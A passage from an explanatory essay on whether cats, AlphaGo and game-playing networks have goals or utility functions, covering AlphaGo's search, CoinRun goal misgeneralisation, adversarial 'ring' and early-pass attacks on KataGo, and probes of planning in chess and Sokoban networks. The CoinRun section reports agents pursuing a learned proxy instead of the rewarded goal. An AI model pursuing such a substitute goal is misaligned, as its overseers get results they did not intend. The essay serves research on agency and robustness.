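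The model contains no reward and no representation of the exit, though anyone who watched only the later escapes would probably say that the cat's goal was to get out. Moving the exit would distinguish the simulated cat from one with that goal, because the simulated cat would go to the old place first.

### Saying hello to the experimenter

In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard argued that the cats in Guthrie and Horton's films were largely greeting the experimenters, rather than using a learned way of escaping. Cats often greet people by rubbing against something nearby, and Guthrie and Horton had sat in full view of the box. Moore and Stuttard found that cats rubbed against a pole when they could see a person, even though rubbing didn't open a door or earn any food.

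*An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats* (Imada, Tsukahara and Imada, 1987) followed this up with four cats. One frequently rubbed its head and flank against the rod when the observer was present, but not when she was absent. The second played with the rod using its paws and rubbed mostly against the front wall. Both cats followed the observer when she moved, staying as close to her as they could. The other two sat still in a back corner. A person's presence clearly mattered to some cats, but only one of the four rubbed the rod much, so the experiment cannot explain every escape that Guthrie and Horton filmed.

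Lewis defends Guthrie and Horton on two points. First, in many of their trials the cat opened the door by breaking a beam of light, which it couldn't rub against, and each cat still settled into its own pose. Second, they wanted to explain why each cat repeated the details of its movements, such as exactly how it rubbed. The greeting explains why the cats rubbed, but not why each cat kept to its own way of rubbing.

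A cat could have rubbed both to greet someone and to open the door. An experimenter could test this by training a cat that can see them and then leaving the room. A cat that had been rubbing only to greet someone should stop, while one that also wanted to get out should still push the pole.

The episode shows how easily an observer can attribute the wrong goal. People who saw a cat press a pole, leave a box and eat had good reason to consider escape and food as goals, but the cat was also responding to the person watching. Orseau and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because most people listing possible goals for a cat in a box would not have included greeting the psychologist.

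### One scale for every urge

A cat may want to eat, catch things and greet people, but it can't do them all at once. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued from this that an animal's motives must be comparable on a single scale, which biologists call a common currency. Stalking and sleeping need the same muscles, so something has to determine which of them the cat does. That requires comparing the two urges, which is possible only if their strengths are of the same kind. In McFarland and Sibly's model, hunger and the sight of food combine into a single tendency to feed, and the animal does whichever activity has the strongest tendency. A very hungry animal that sees poor food can have the same tendency to feed as a slightly hungry one that sees good food.

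Animals trade off one need against another. In 1998 Márta Balaskó and Michel Cabanac gave young iguanas ordinary food under a heat lamp and put lettuce, which iguanas like, in a cold corner. The iguanas went to the corner less often when it was colder, as we would expect if they weighed food and warmth in a common currency.

However, an animal can choose between activities without measuring them on one scale. A cat could follow the rule "run from dogs; if there are none, attack anything small that moves; otherwise eat if hungry; otherwise sleep". This rule always settles what to do, and it would make a cat leave its dish for a rat, as Adamec's cats did. It explains the iguanas' behavior less well, because they responded to small changes in the drawbacks of a choice, but a longer list of rules could reproduce that too.

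Being able to compare all of a cat's urges on a common scale would also not be enough to show that it has an overall utility function. If its urge to attack is stronger than its urge to eat, we know it will attack next, but not whether it prefers a world with a dead rat and no salmon to one with salmon and a live rat. The cat may be responding to what is in front of it without comparing where the two actions lead.

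Some of the best evidence for a common currency comes from monkeys' brains. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey was equally willing to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B. Some neurons fired at about the same rate when it chose either, and faster when it chose two drops of A or six of B. These neurons responded to how much the monkey valued what it chose, regardless of which juice it was or which way the monkey had to look to choose it.

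In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues showed that weak electrical stimulation of this region could push monkeys towards one of the offers, so the neurons seem to affect choices as well as reflecting them. But he had found in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same extra drop changes their firing more when all the offers are small. Their firing rate is therefore useful for comparing the drinks available today, but it doesn't by itself give each drink a lasting value. Both juices also satisfy thirst, so these experiments don't show that the same neurons would compare a drink with sleep or safety.

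In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not normally use such values. Researchers infer value from choices, and many other things change along with it. A monkey offered more of a juice it likes will pay closer attention, become more excited and prepare to move faster, so a neuron that responds to any of these may look like one that represents value. People can also choose by simple rules that don't require values, such as picking the option that is better on the most important feature.

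Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may learn what to do directly. For example, a monkey could become a little more likely to repeat a choice each time it turns out better than usual. After enough trials, it would choose one drop of A over two of B, and four drops of B over one of A. An economist could calculate that A is worth three times as much as B, although the monkey has stored only tendencies to choose. This explains how consistent choices could arise without stored values, but the monkey still needs some signal that a choice turned out better than usual. If the same signal is used for drinks, naps and escapes, learning may still depend on a common currency. That currency would measure how good past results were, not how good the current options are.

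### Acting for tomorrow's hunger

An overall ranking of world states would have to include future ones. A cat with such a ranking might prefer not to be hungry tomorrow, and act on that preference today even with a full stomach. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can do this, and other animals prepare for the future only by instinct or because of what they need now. A young squirrel, for example, hides nuts before its first winter, though it can't know from experience that food will become scarce.

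The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and find it again. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published two experiments in 2007. In the first, they shut jays overnight in a row of compartments. In the mornings the birds were either at one end, where they got breakfast, or at the other, where they got none. In the evenings they could eat powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide. After six days, the researchers gave them whole nuts for the first time one evening, and the jays hid about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast as in the one with it.

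The jays got only one such evening, so they could not have learned from earlier rewards that hiding nuts there was a good idea. In the second experiment, one room always had peanuts for breakfast and the other always had dog kibble. The jays tended to hide peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room.

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis were not convinced. They pointed out that the jays may have been somewhat hungry when they hid the nuts, in which case they were not acting against their present needs. The birds might also have an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around, which would lead them to put peanuts where they had not found any before, without imagining the next morning.

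Another experiment from Clayton's group, also published in 2007, addressed the first objection more directly. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food normally prefers to eat and hide something else. The researchers let jays fill up on one food before hiding, and on a different food before recovering what they had hidden, so the jays would want the first food again at recovery. After experience with this arrangement, the jays began to hide more of the first food, even though they had just filled up on it. Their appetite at the time doesn't easily explain this, although the groups were small and the birds had had a chance to learn from the first round.

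The second objection is still open, and a more recent experiment makes the first result look less secure. In 2021 Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues tested whether Eurasian jays, a related species that had seemed to plan in earlier work, were planning or just tended to hide food wherever it had been scarce. In two experiments, the birds did neither and spread their food about evenly over the available places. Scrub-jays may be different, but the evidence that any jay plans for future hunger comes from a few small experiments. Those experiments also tested hiding food, which jays have evolved to do unusually well, so it would be risky to assume that cats can plan for future hunger too.

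### What a cat's goals cover

Cats have goals in the ordinary sense. *What's inside your cat's head?* (Vitale Shreve and Udell, 2015) reviews experiments in which cats look for a hidden object where they saw it disappear. In 1983, Bruno Poucet and colleagues reported that when a screen hid the place cats were heading for, they tended to take the shorter way around it. A cat that does this changes its route to reach the same outcome, much like one that finds another way into the kitchen when the door is shut.

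To have an overall utility function, a cat would have to weigh such outcomes on a common scale. AlphaGo only has to win one game, but a cat has to divide its time among hunting, eating, resting and seeking company. Its choices could come from a common scale or from urges that interrupt one another. None of the experiments on cats measured how much food a cat would give up for a chase, or how much warmth for a person's company. Without such measurements, a single ranking of world states could still describe a cat, but Leyhausen's separate urges explain its hunting at least as well.

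## AlphaGo: a move chosen to win

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White usually gets 7.5 extra points to make up for Black moving first, and the half point rules out draws. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo chooses a move without doing so. AlphaGo's makers published what they trained it to do, whereas researchers have to infer from experiments what a cat is after.

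### The parts of the program

DeepMind built AlphaGo from several learned components and a hand-written search procedure. The policy network is a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and it predicted the human player's next move correctly up to 57% of the time. A cruder program, the rollout policy, predicts only 24% of moves correctly but takes 2 millionths of a second per move instead of 3 thousandths.

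DeepMind then made a copy of the policy network and improved it by playing it against earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for any move before the end. Training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that simulates 100,000 continuations per move.

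The value network estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind had the improved network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The value network learned to predict the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A value of v corresponds to a winning probability of (1 + v)/2, so 0.6 means an 80% chance.

AlphaGo played better with the policy network that imitates people than with the improved one, so it uses the imitating network during matches. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas the improved network concentrates on a single best move and leaves the search fewer moves to explore.

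### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo runs many simulations before each move. Each one has three steps:

1. AlphaGo starts from the current position and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on, until it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored. This position is called a leaf.
2. It scores the leaf.
3. It adds the score to the record of every move that led there.

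In step 1, the most promising move a in a position s is the one with the highest value of Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where

u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average score of the simulations that have gone through the move. The second term, u, is a bonus for exploration. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the sum counts the simulations that have tried any move from that position. The constant c was 5 when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. At first, the search therefore favors moves that people would probably play, but a move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it, and in the long run the choice depends on the average score. On the opponent's turns, the search scores moves from the opponent's side, so it assumes that both players are trying to win.

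The score of a leaf combines two estimates:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate. The rollout policy quickly plays the game to the end for both sides, and z is +1 if AlphaGo wins and −1 if it loses. AlphaGo played best when λ was 0.5, which gives v and z equal weight.

Suppose a simplified search has run 100 simulations on three candidate moves.

| Move | Probability (P) | Simulations (N) | Average score (Q) | Bonus (u) | Q + u |
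|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The next simulation goes through C. If the value network gives the leaf 0.3 but the quick game ends in a loss, the leaf scores 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35. C's average falls to 0.33 and its total to 0.75, which is still the highest, so the search tries C again. If the three averages stayed near 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, about 8,300 of the first 10,000 simulations would go through C, although the policy network gave it the lowest probability.

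When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, not the one with the highest average. If a fourth move, D, had been simulated only once and scored 0.9, it would have the best average, but that one quick game may have gone well by luck. Counting simulations is less sensitive to such outliers. The two methods usually pick the same move, because the search keeps returning to moves that score well. In matches, AlphaGo searches for longer when they disagree.

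### What the objective covers

AlphaGo's scores measure only who wins the current game, with a win counting as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose one move gives it a 92% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives it an 88% chance of winning by twenty. AlphaGo chooses the first, which is worth 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, over the second, which is worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If every loss were by ten points, a program that maximised its expected margin would choose the second move, which is worth 0.88 × 20 − 0.12 × 10 = 16.4 points, compared with 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 10 = −0.34 for the first.

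A spectator who expects a strong player to win by as much as possible may therefore mistake AlphaGo's safe moves for careless ones. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, by half a point in their first game. The margin alone doesn't show that the game was close, because the program chose moves for their chance of winning, not for the size of the win.

AlphaGo's objective also covers only the current game. A person who plays five games against the same opponent might save a surprise opening for the last one. AlphaGo's scores give no weight to later games, so it would never accept a slightly lower chance of winning one game to improve its chance in another.

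Even within a game, AlphaGo's decision to resign doesn't follow from its objective of winning. It resigns when its estimated chance of winning drops below 10%. Resigning is worth −1, while playing on with a 9% chance is worth 0.09 − 0.91 = −0.82, so a program that played only to win would never resign. Engineers added the resignation rule separately. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained with a similar rule to save computing time on games that were clearly lost.

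### Two moves against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in Seoul. This version worked in much the same way as the one that beat Fan Hui, but it had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that AlphaGo played using its search.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Google Arts & Culture describes it as contrary to all conventional teaching, and AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that the move convinced him it was creative.

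The move did come out of a calculation of probabilities. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that it must have had a very high average score to make up for the low chance of a human playing it. The formula shows roughly how this could happen. If P is 0.0001, the bonus for a move that the search hasn't tried is 0.0005 times the square root of the number of simulations so far. If the other moves have totals of about 0.1 and an untried move starts with an average of 0, the search will first try the move after about 40,000 simulations. Its bonus then halves, so it can become the most-visited move only by scoring well.

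"AlphaGo is playing to win" explains move 37 better than "AlphaGo is playing like an expert", which would have practically ruled the move out. Hardly anyone could have used the first description to predict the move, because they would have needed to know that it was good. But the description did predict the result. A weaker player watching AlphaGo can't say where its next stone will go, but can be fairly confident that it will win.

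The description failed in the fourth game. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's 78th move, in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but that its estimate of its chance of winning stayed at around 70% until about move 87 and then collapsed. Until then, anyone who expected AlphaGo to respond like a strong player in trouble would have been wrong. It then played several moves that commentators thought were plainly bad, and eventually resigned.

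Those bad moves may also have come from trying to win. When every sensible move seems to lose, they all get similarly low scores. A crude threat can then score slightly better, because the weak rollout policy sometimes fails to answer it in the quick games. A professional will answer it, and AlphaGo may lose points by playing it, but AlphaGo's objective doesn't reward losing by less. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the moves alone.

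In June 2016, Aja Huang of DeepMind said that the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its lead after move 78. The team had made AlphaGo better at winning without changing its objective, so the loss was evidence about its competence rather than its goal. Researchers have since found other unusual ways of playing that defeat strong Go programs.

### Which part has the goal?

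AlphaGo has a utility function in the descriptive sense, but the obvious candidate, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, fits its moves only if we also allow for its mistaken estimates and its resignation rule. A function fitted directly to a trained Go program's moves would probably be messier than "win every game", because it would also have to reproduce quirks from training. Some participants in online discussions of AI safety conclude that such a program doesn't really have winning as its utility function. But "win" describes the program's aim both before and after DeepMind fixed it, whereas a function with every quirk built in would no longer have fit after the change.

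This function predicts AlphaGo's results very well and its single moves less well. The single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs, as we would expect of a capable player trying to win.

AlphaGo also has a utility function in the internal sense, more clearly than any animal does. It compares possible moves by their estimated chance of winning, and its code includes the rule for deciding who has won a finished game. The whole program is therefore an optimizer by Hubinger's definition, but its parts are not, and they have different aims.

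| Part | What DeepMind designed it to do | What it does in a match |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Predict human moves | Suggests moves for the search to try |
| Rollout policy | Predict human moves quickly | Plays quick games to the end |
| Improved policy network | Beat earlier versions of itself | Nothing |
| Value network | Predict the winner | Scores leaves |
| Search | Find moves that lead to wins | Chooses the move |

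Only the improved policy network learned to win, and AlphaGo doesn't use it during the match. The value network predicts the outcome of the game, and if an engineer changed the search so that AlphaGo chose moves with low scores on its own turns, the same networks would help it lose. The goal of winning therefore depends on how the search uses the networks, and we wouldn't find it by examining any one network alone.

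Training had yet another target, which was to improve the networks' results or predictions over millions of examples. Training ended before the match began, and AlphaGo doesn't adjust its networks during a game or choose moves to become a better player.

AlphaGo Zero has a simpler design, with a single network that produces both the move probabilities p and the value v. It learned without human games by playing against itself, and it doesn't use quick games to score leaves. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

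(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that were given a high probability by π, the search's distribution over moves. The third penalises large weights. The network gradually learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search found by looking ahead, which makes the next search stronger.

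After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network could play well without any search, by choosing its most probable move. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and its network alone at 3,055, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 of the full program that beat Fan Hui, which used search. A program that compares many continuations and one that compares none can therefore be about equally strong. As with the two noughts-and-crosses players, the difference may matter only in an unfamiliar situation.

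### Does it want to win?

Dennett's standard example of the intentional stance is a chess computer, whose opponent predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, for systems that keep steering towards an outcome when something gets in the way. AlphaGo wants to win in this sense. If Lee blocks one plan, it looks for another, and we should expect it to do so even in positions nobody has seen before.

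A rival view is that AlphaGo only acts on dispositions that led to wins in training. If so, it should play well in positions like those it trained on, and possibly very badly elsewhere. This view explains the fourth game more easily, but it fits AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search better than a program that works out the consequences of its moves.

A change in the rules would help distinguish the two views. Silver and colleagues kept White's bonus at 7.5 points even in games where the other program started with extra stones, because the value network had learned to predict results with that bonus. If the bonus fell to 5.5 points, White would lose by 1.5 points in a position it used to win by half a point. An engineer could easily make the quick games follow the new rule, but the value network would keep predicting results under the old one. Half of each leaf's score would then track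 the new way of winning, as the behaviourist view leads us to expect, while the other half would reflect a disposition that no longer helped the program win.

Butlin takes a third approach, which depends on how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Dretske would count a bird's pecking as an action if the bird learned to peck when its visual system detects red pellets, because it learned the connection between that internal state and the behaviour. Butlin objects that an image classifier would pass this test too. He therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs to increase reward over a whole episode, such as a game.

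His account gives clear answers in several cases:

- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.
- A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent if it has learned nothing.
- A program that plays many rounds and learns from the average total reward that followed each action is an agent.
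- A program trained to copy an agent's moves is not an agent, even if it behaves identically.

Butlin doesn't discuss AlphaGo, but we can apply these answers to its parts. The ordinary policy network only copies human moves, so it has no goal of its own. Without the networks, the search would be a planner that had learned nothing. The improved policy network is an agent because it learned from the results of whole games. The value network then learned from this network's games which positions lead to wins, so AlphaGo as a whole plausibly has the goal of winning. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case because it learned entirely from its own play. Both systems had stopped learning by the time of a match, but Butlin holds that a frozen system is still an agent if such learning explains what it does.

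This account predicts little about AlphaGo's next move, but it provides a standard for judging that move. If learning gave AlphaGo the goal of winning, its reply to Lee's 78th move was a failure by AlphaGo's own standard, as well as a disappointment for DeepMind. The account also implies that a program trained only on AlphaGo's moves would have no such standard, even if it copied AlphaGo's play perfectly. This distinction helps predict what the copy will do only if the difference in training also makes it play differently in new positions. Butlin says that he isn't trying to define goal-directed behaviour as animal psychologists use the term.

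### AlphaGo and the cat

AlphaGo and a hungry cat both change what they do to reach an outcome, but they differ in almost every other way that matters for a utility function.

| | AlphaGo | A cat |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | A scoring rule in the code, and an estimated chance of winning for each move | None that researchers have identified |
| Range of situations | Positions on a Go board | Houses, gardens, prey, rivals and people |
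| Flexibility of means | Any legal move, including ones people would not consider | Stalking, detours and learned tricks, with a limited grasp of how they work |
| Competing drives | None | Hunger, hunting, rest, safety and company |
| When the task ends | It has nothing left to choose | It turns to something else, and hunger returns later |

AlphaGo is more flexible than the cat in one way and much less flexible in another. Move 37 was a means to winning that expert players had overlooked, whereas cats in the string experiment often pulled the wrong string. But AlphaGo can only place stones, pass or resign. To train AlphaGo Zero for a different game, engineers would have to replace the rules, the scoring and the network's board input format, and stop using any symmetries that the new game lacks. A cat that moves from a flat to a farm can start looking for food with the body and brain it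 already has.

AlphaGo also has the common currency that biologists look for in animals. During a game it may have to choose between saving a group of stones on the left and taking territory on the right, and it compares the two by converting both into a chance of winning. If giving up ten points on the left raises that chance from 80% to 83%, it gives them up. It can compare everything on the board this way. The value of points changes with the position, since ten points may decide one game and be irrelevant to another.

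Nobody has measured comparable rates for a cat. A cat's behaviour over a day is harder to summarise than AlphaGo's, partly because AlphaGo doesn't have to weigh a win against anything else, while a cat that has killed a mouse still has to choose whether to eat it, carry it home, or leave it and go to sleep.

AlphaGo therefore has a clearer utility function than the cat, but over a much smaller domain. The cat has many goals, with no evident overall goal that combines them. DeepMind could give AlphaGo a single objective because the rules of Go already define a win, and DeepMind never had to decide how much a win was worth compared with the electricity used to get it.

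## Game-playing networks in unfamiliar situations

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it from images of the screen. The network earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so its design objective was to collect coins. It practised on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the network usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

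The agent still got past the obstacles on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

A later experiment with the same design, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why the agent's score alone is misleading. With the coin in a random place, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels without turning aside for it, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

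### Why training could not separate the two goals

In the training levels, an agent that headed for the coin and one that headed for the end of the level would have received the same reward every time, so training did not favour either, however long it lasted. The result depended on which behaviour was easier to learn. Going right is the same in every level, whereas heading for the coin requires finding it on the screen.

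When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

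In another maze the reward was a yellow line. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because the training didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

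### Does the runner want the wall?

"The end of the level" could mean the wall or as far right as possible. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

The training method used a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic helps train the component that chooses the moves, but the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

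One could still argue that the agent wants coins but has a false belief about where they are, like the version of the blue-minimizing robot that never learned about holograms. If the agent believed the coin was at the wall, it should have stopped there, but if it believed the coin was always further right, it would have behaved as it did. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has a strange goal or is pursuing a normal one in a strange way. Reading the CoinRun agent's code wouldn't settle the question either, because the agent has no written objective that it consults as it plays.

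Langosco and colleagues also tried Orseau's agent-or-device test on routes they generated in a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the goal's old location was the work of an agent, the same as for a route to its new location. The probability was 0.07 for a route that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised path. The test can therefore detect competent pursuit of the wrong place, but they applied it to these artificial routes and not to CoinRun.

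### KataGo and the rings

KataGo, an open-source Go program, does have a written objective. It combines a neural network with a search much like AlphaGo's, but the search also takes the score into account. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the utility of a finished game as

U = ±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x is the margin in points, x₀ is the margin predicted when the search begins, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the score matters. If c is 0.5 on a 19×19 board, an extra point near the predicted margin is worth about 0.017, while an extra percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. KataGo may therefore accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a larger margin, which AlphaGo would never do. The value of a given margin also changes during the game, because x₀ changes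 from move to move.

The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. In one test, the attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Human amateurs beat the attacker, so it did not win by being good at Go.

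People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough that a professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only a little search. But after more training, the attacker won nearly half its games against the same network when the network used much more search.

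Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on newer networks and tried two other repairs. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. The table gives the best results of attackers that used rings, including one from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research group FAR.AI. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

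| KataGo network or variant | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
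| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates are an imperfect measure of progress because each attacker had a different amount of training. Tseng and colleagues note that the repairs increased the compute needed for attacks. Defending against any one attack took little compute, but each defence failed against a newly trained attacker, usually one that used a slightly different ring. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to deal with.

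KataGo's public training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The KataGo project says they are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, but its announcements include no tests against rings. The transformer in the table lost 78% of its games, so the new design alone is no reason to expect that the weakness is gone.

### A missing goal or a bad estimate?

KataGo seems to lose these games because it misjudges rings, although someone who saw only its losses might conclude that it doesn't really try to win. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose. The estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

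David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may count the empty points around a group by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same empty points several times and greatly overestimates the group's safety. The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training instead, because a program that plays only against itself may seldom meet the positions that would expose the error.

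More search also helped KataGo, lowering the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72% as KataGo went from about four thousand visits per move to ten million. We would expect this if the program were trying to win but relying on a faulty estimate, since a deeper search can reveal that the ring is in danger. The CoinRun agent had no comparable difficulty. It ran past the coin even though it could see it and had the skills to reach it.

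The explanation is less convincing when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues' first attacker exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too, and won 99.9% of its games. Without search, KataGo takes its moves directly from its policy network, and no part of the program uses the written utility function to compare the moves' outcomes. The network may have misjudged the score, or it may only have had a disposition to pass when the board looked settled. The researchers stopped this attack by adding a rule against early passes, which made KataGo safer without changing what the network had learned.

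### Plans inside the network

If a network's code doesn't contain a goal and its behaviour is ambiguous, researchers can look at its internal activity. Jenner and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), with the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. This network proposes a move without any search, so nobody programmed it to look ahead. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without considering later moves, and collected three kinds of evidence:

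- They replaced the network's activity for one square of the board with its activity from a slightly different position, and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell. Squares where later moves in the best line would land had unusually large effects.
- They blocked a single connection that carried information between the squares of a later move and an earlier one. This too reduced the odds of the correct move far more than one would expect from such a small change.
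- They trained a probe, which is a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activity. It identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

The probe alone would be weak evidence. The position on the board determines the best later move, so a powerful enough probe could compute that move even if the network never did. That is why researchers keep probes simple. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses the information. Disturbing the activity associated with a later move makes the network choose a worse move now.

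Behaviour alone could not have shown this, just as it could not have shown that the noughts-and-crosses player used a table. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play at a time, and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider alternatives and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

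Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learned from rewards, without a built-in planner or world model. Using probes, they could read from its internal activity which way it would later move and push boxes. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time, which can improve a plan but not a fixed set of reactions. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations at once.

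Model-free learning can therefore produce a planner, although in the simple account of rats it produces habits. But a network that plans may not act on its plans. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) returns to Leela and examines puzzles in which the network seems to find the right move partway through its calculation and then discards it. It concludes that the look-ahead can work normally in these positions while learned preferences for other moves override it. Someone who predicted the network's move from its plan would therefore have been wrong.

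A plan shows how a system chooses its actions and may also show what they are meant to achieve. If the CoinRun agent had a plan that a probe could read, researchers could check, before the agent moved, whether the plan ended at the coin. Langosco and colleagues did not look for a plan, and they point out that an agent can pursue the wrong objective without any internal process of optimisation. Their agent may simply react to the screen, jumping when there is an obstacle ahead and otherwise running right. It could then succeed on all 100,000 training levels without representing the coin, the wall or anything else as an outcome to reach.

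## Language models: stated preferences and long tasks

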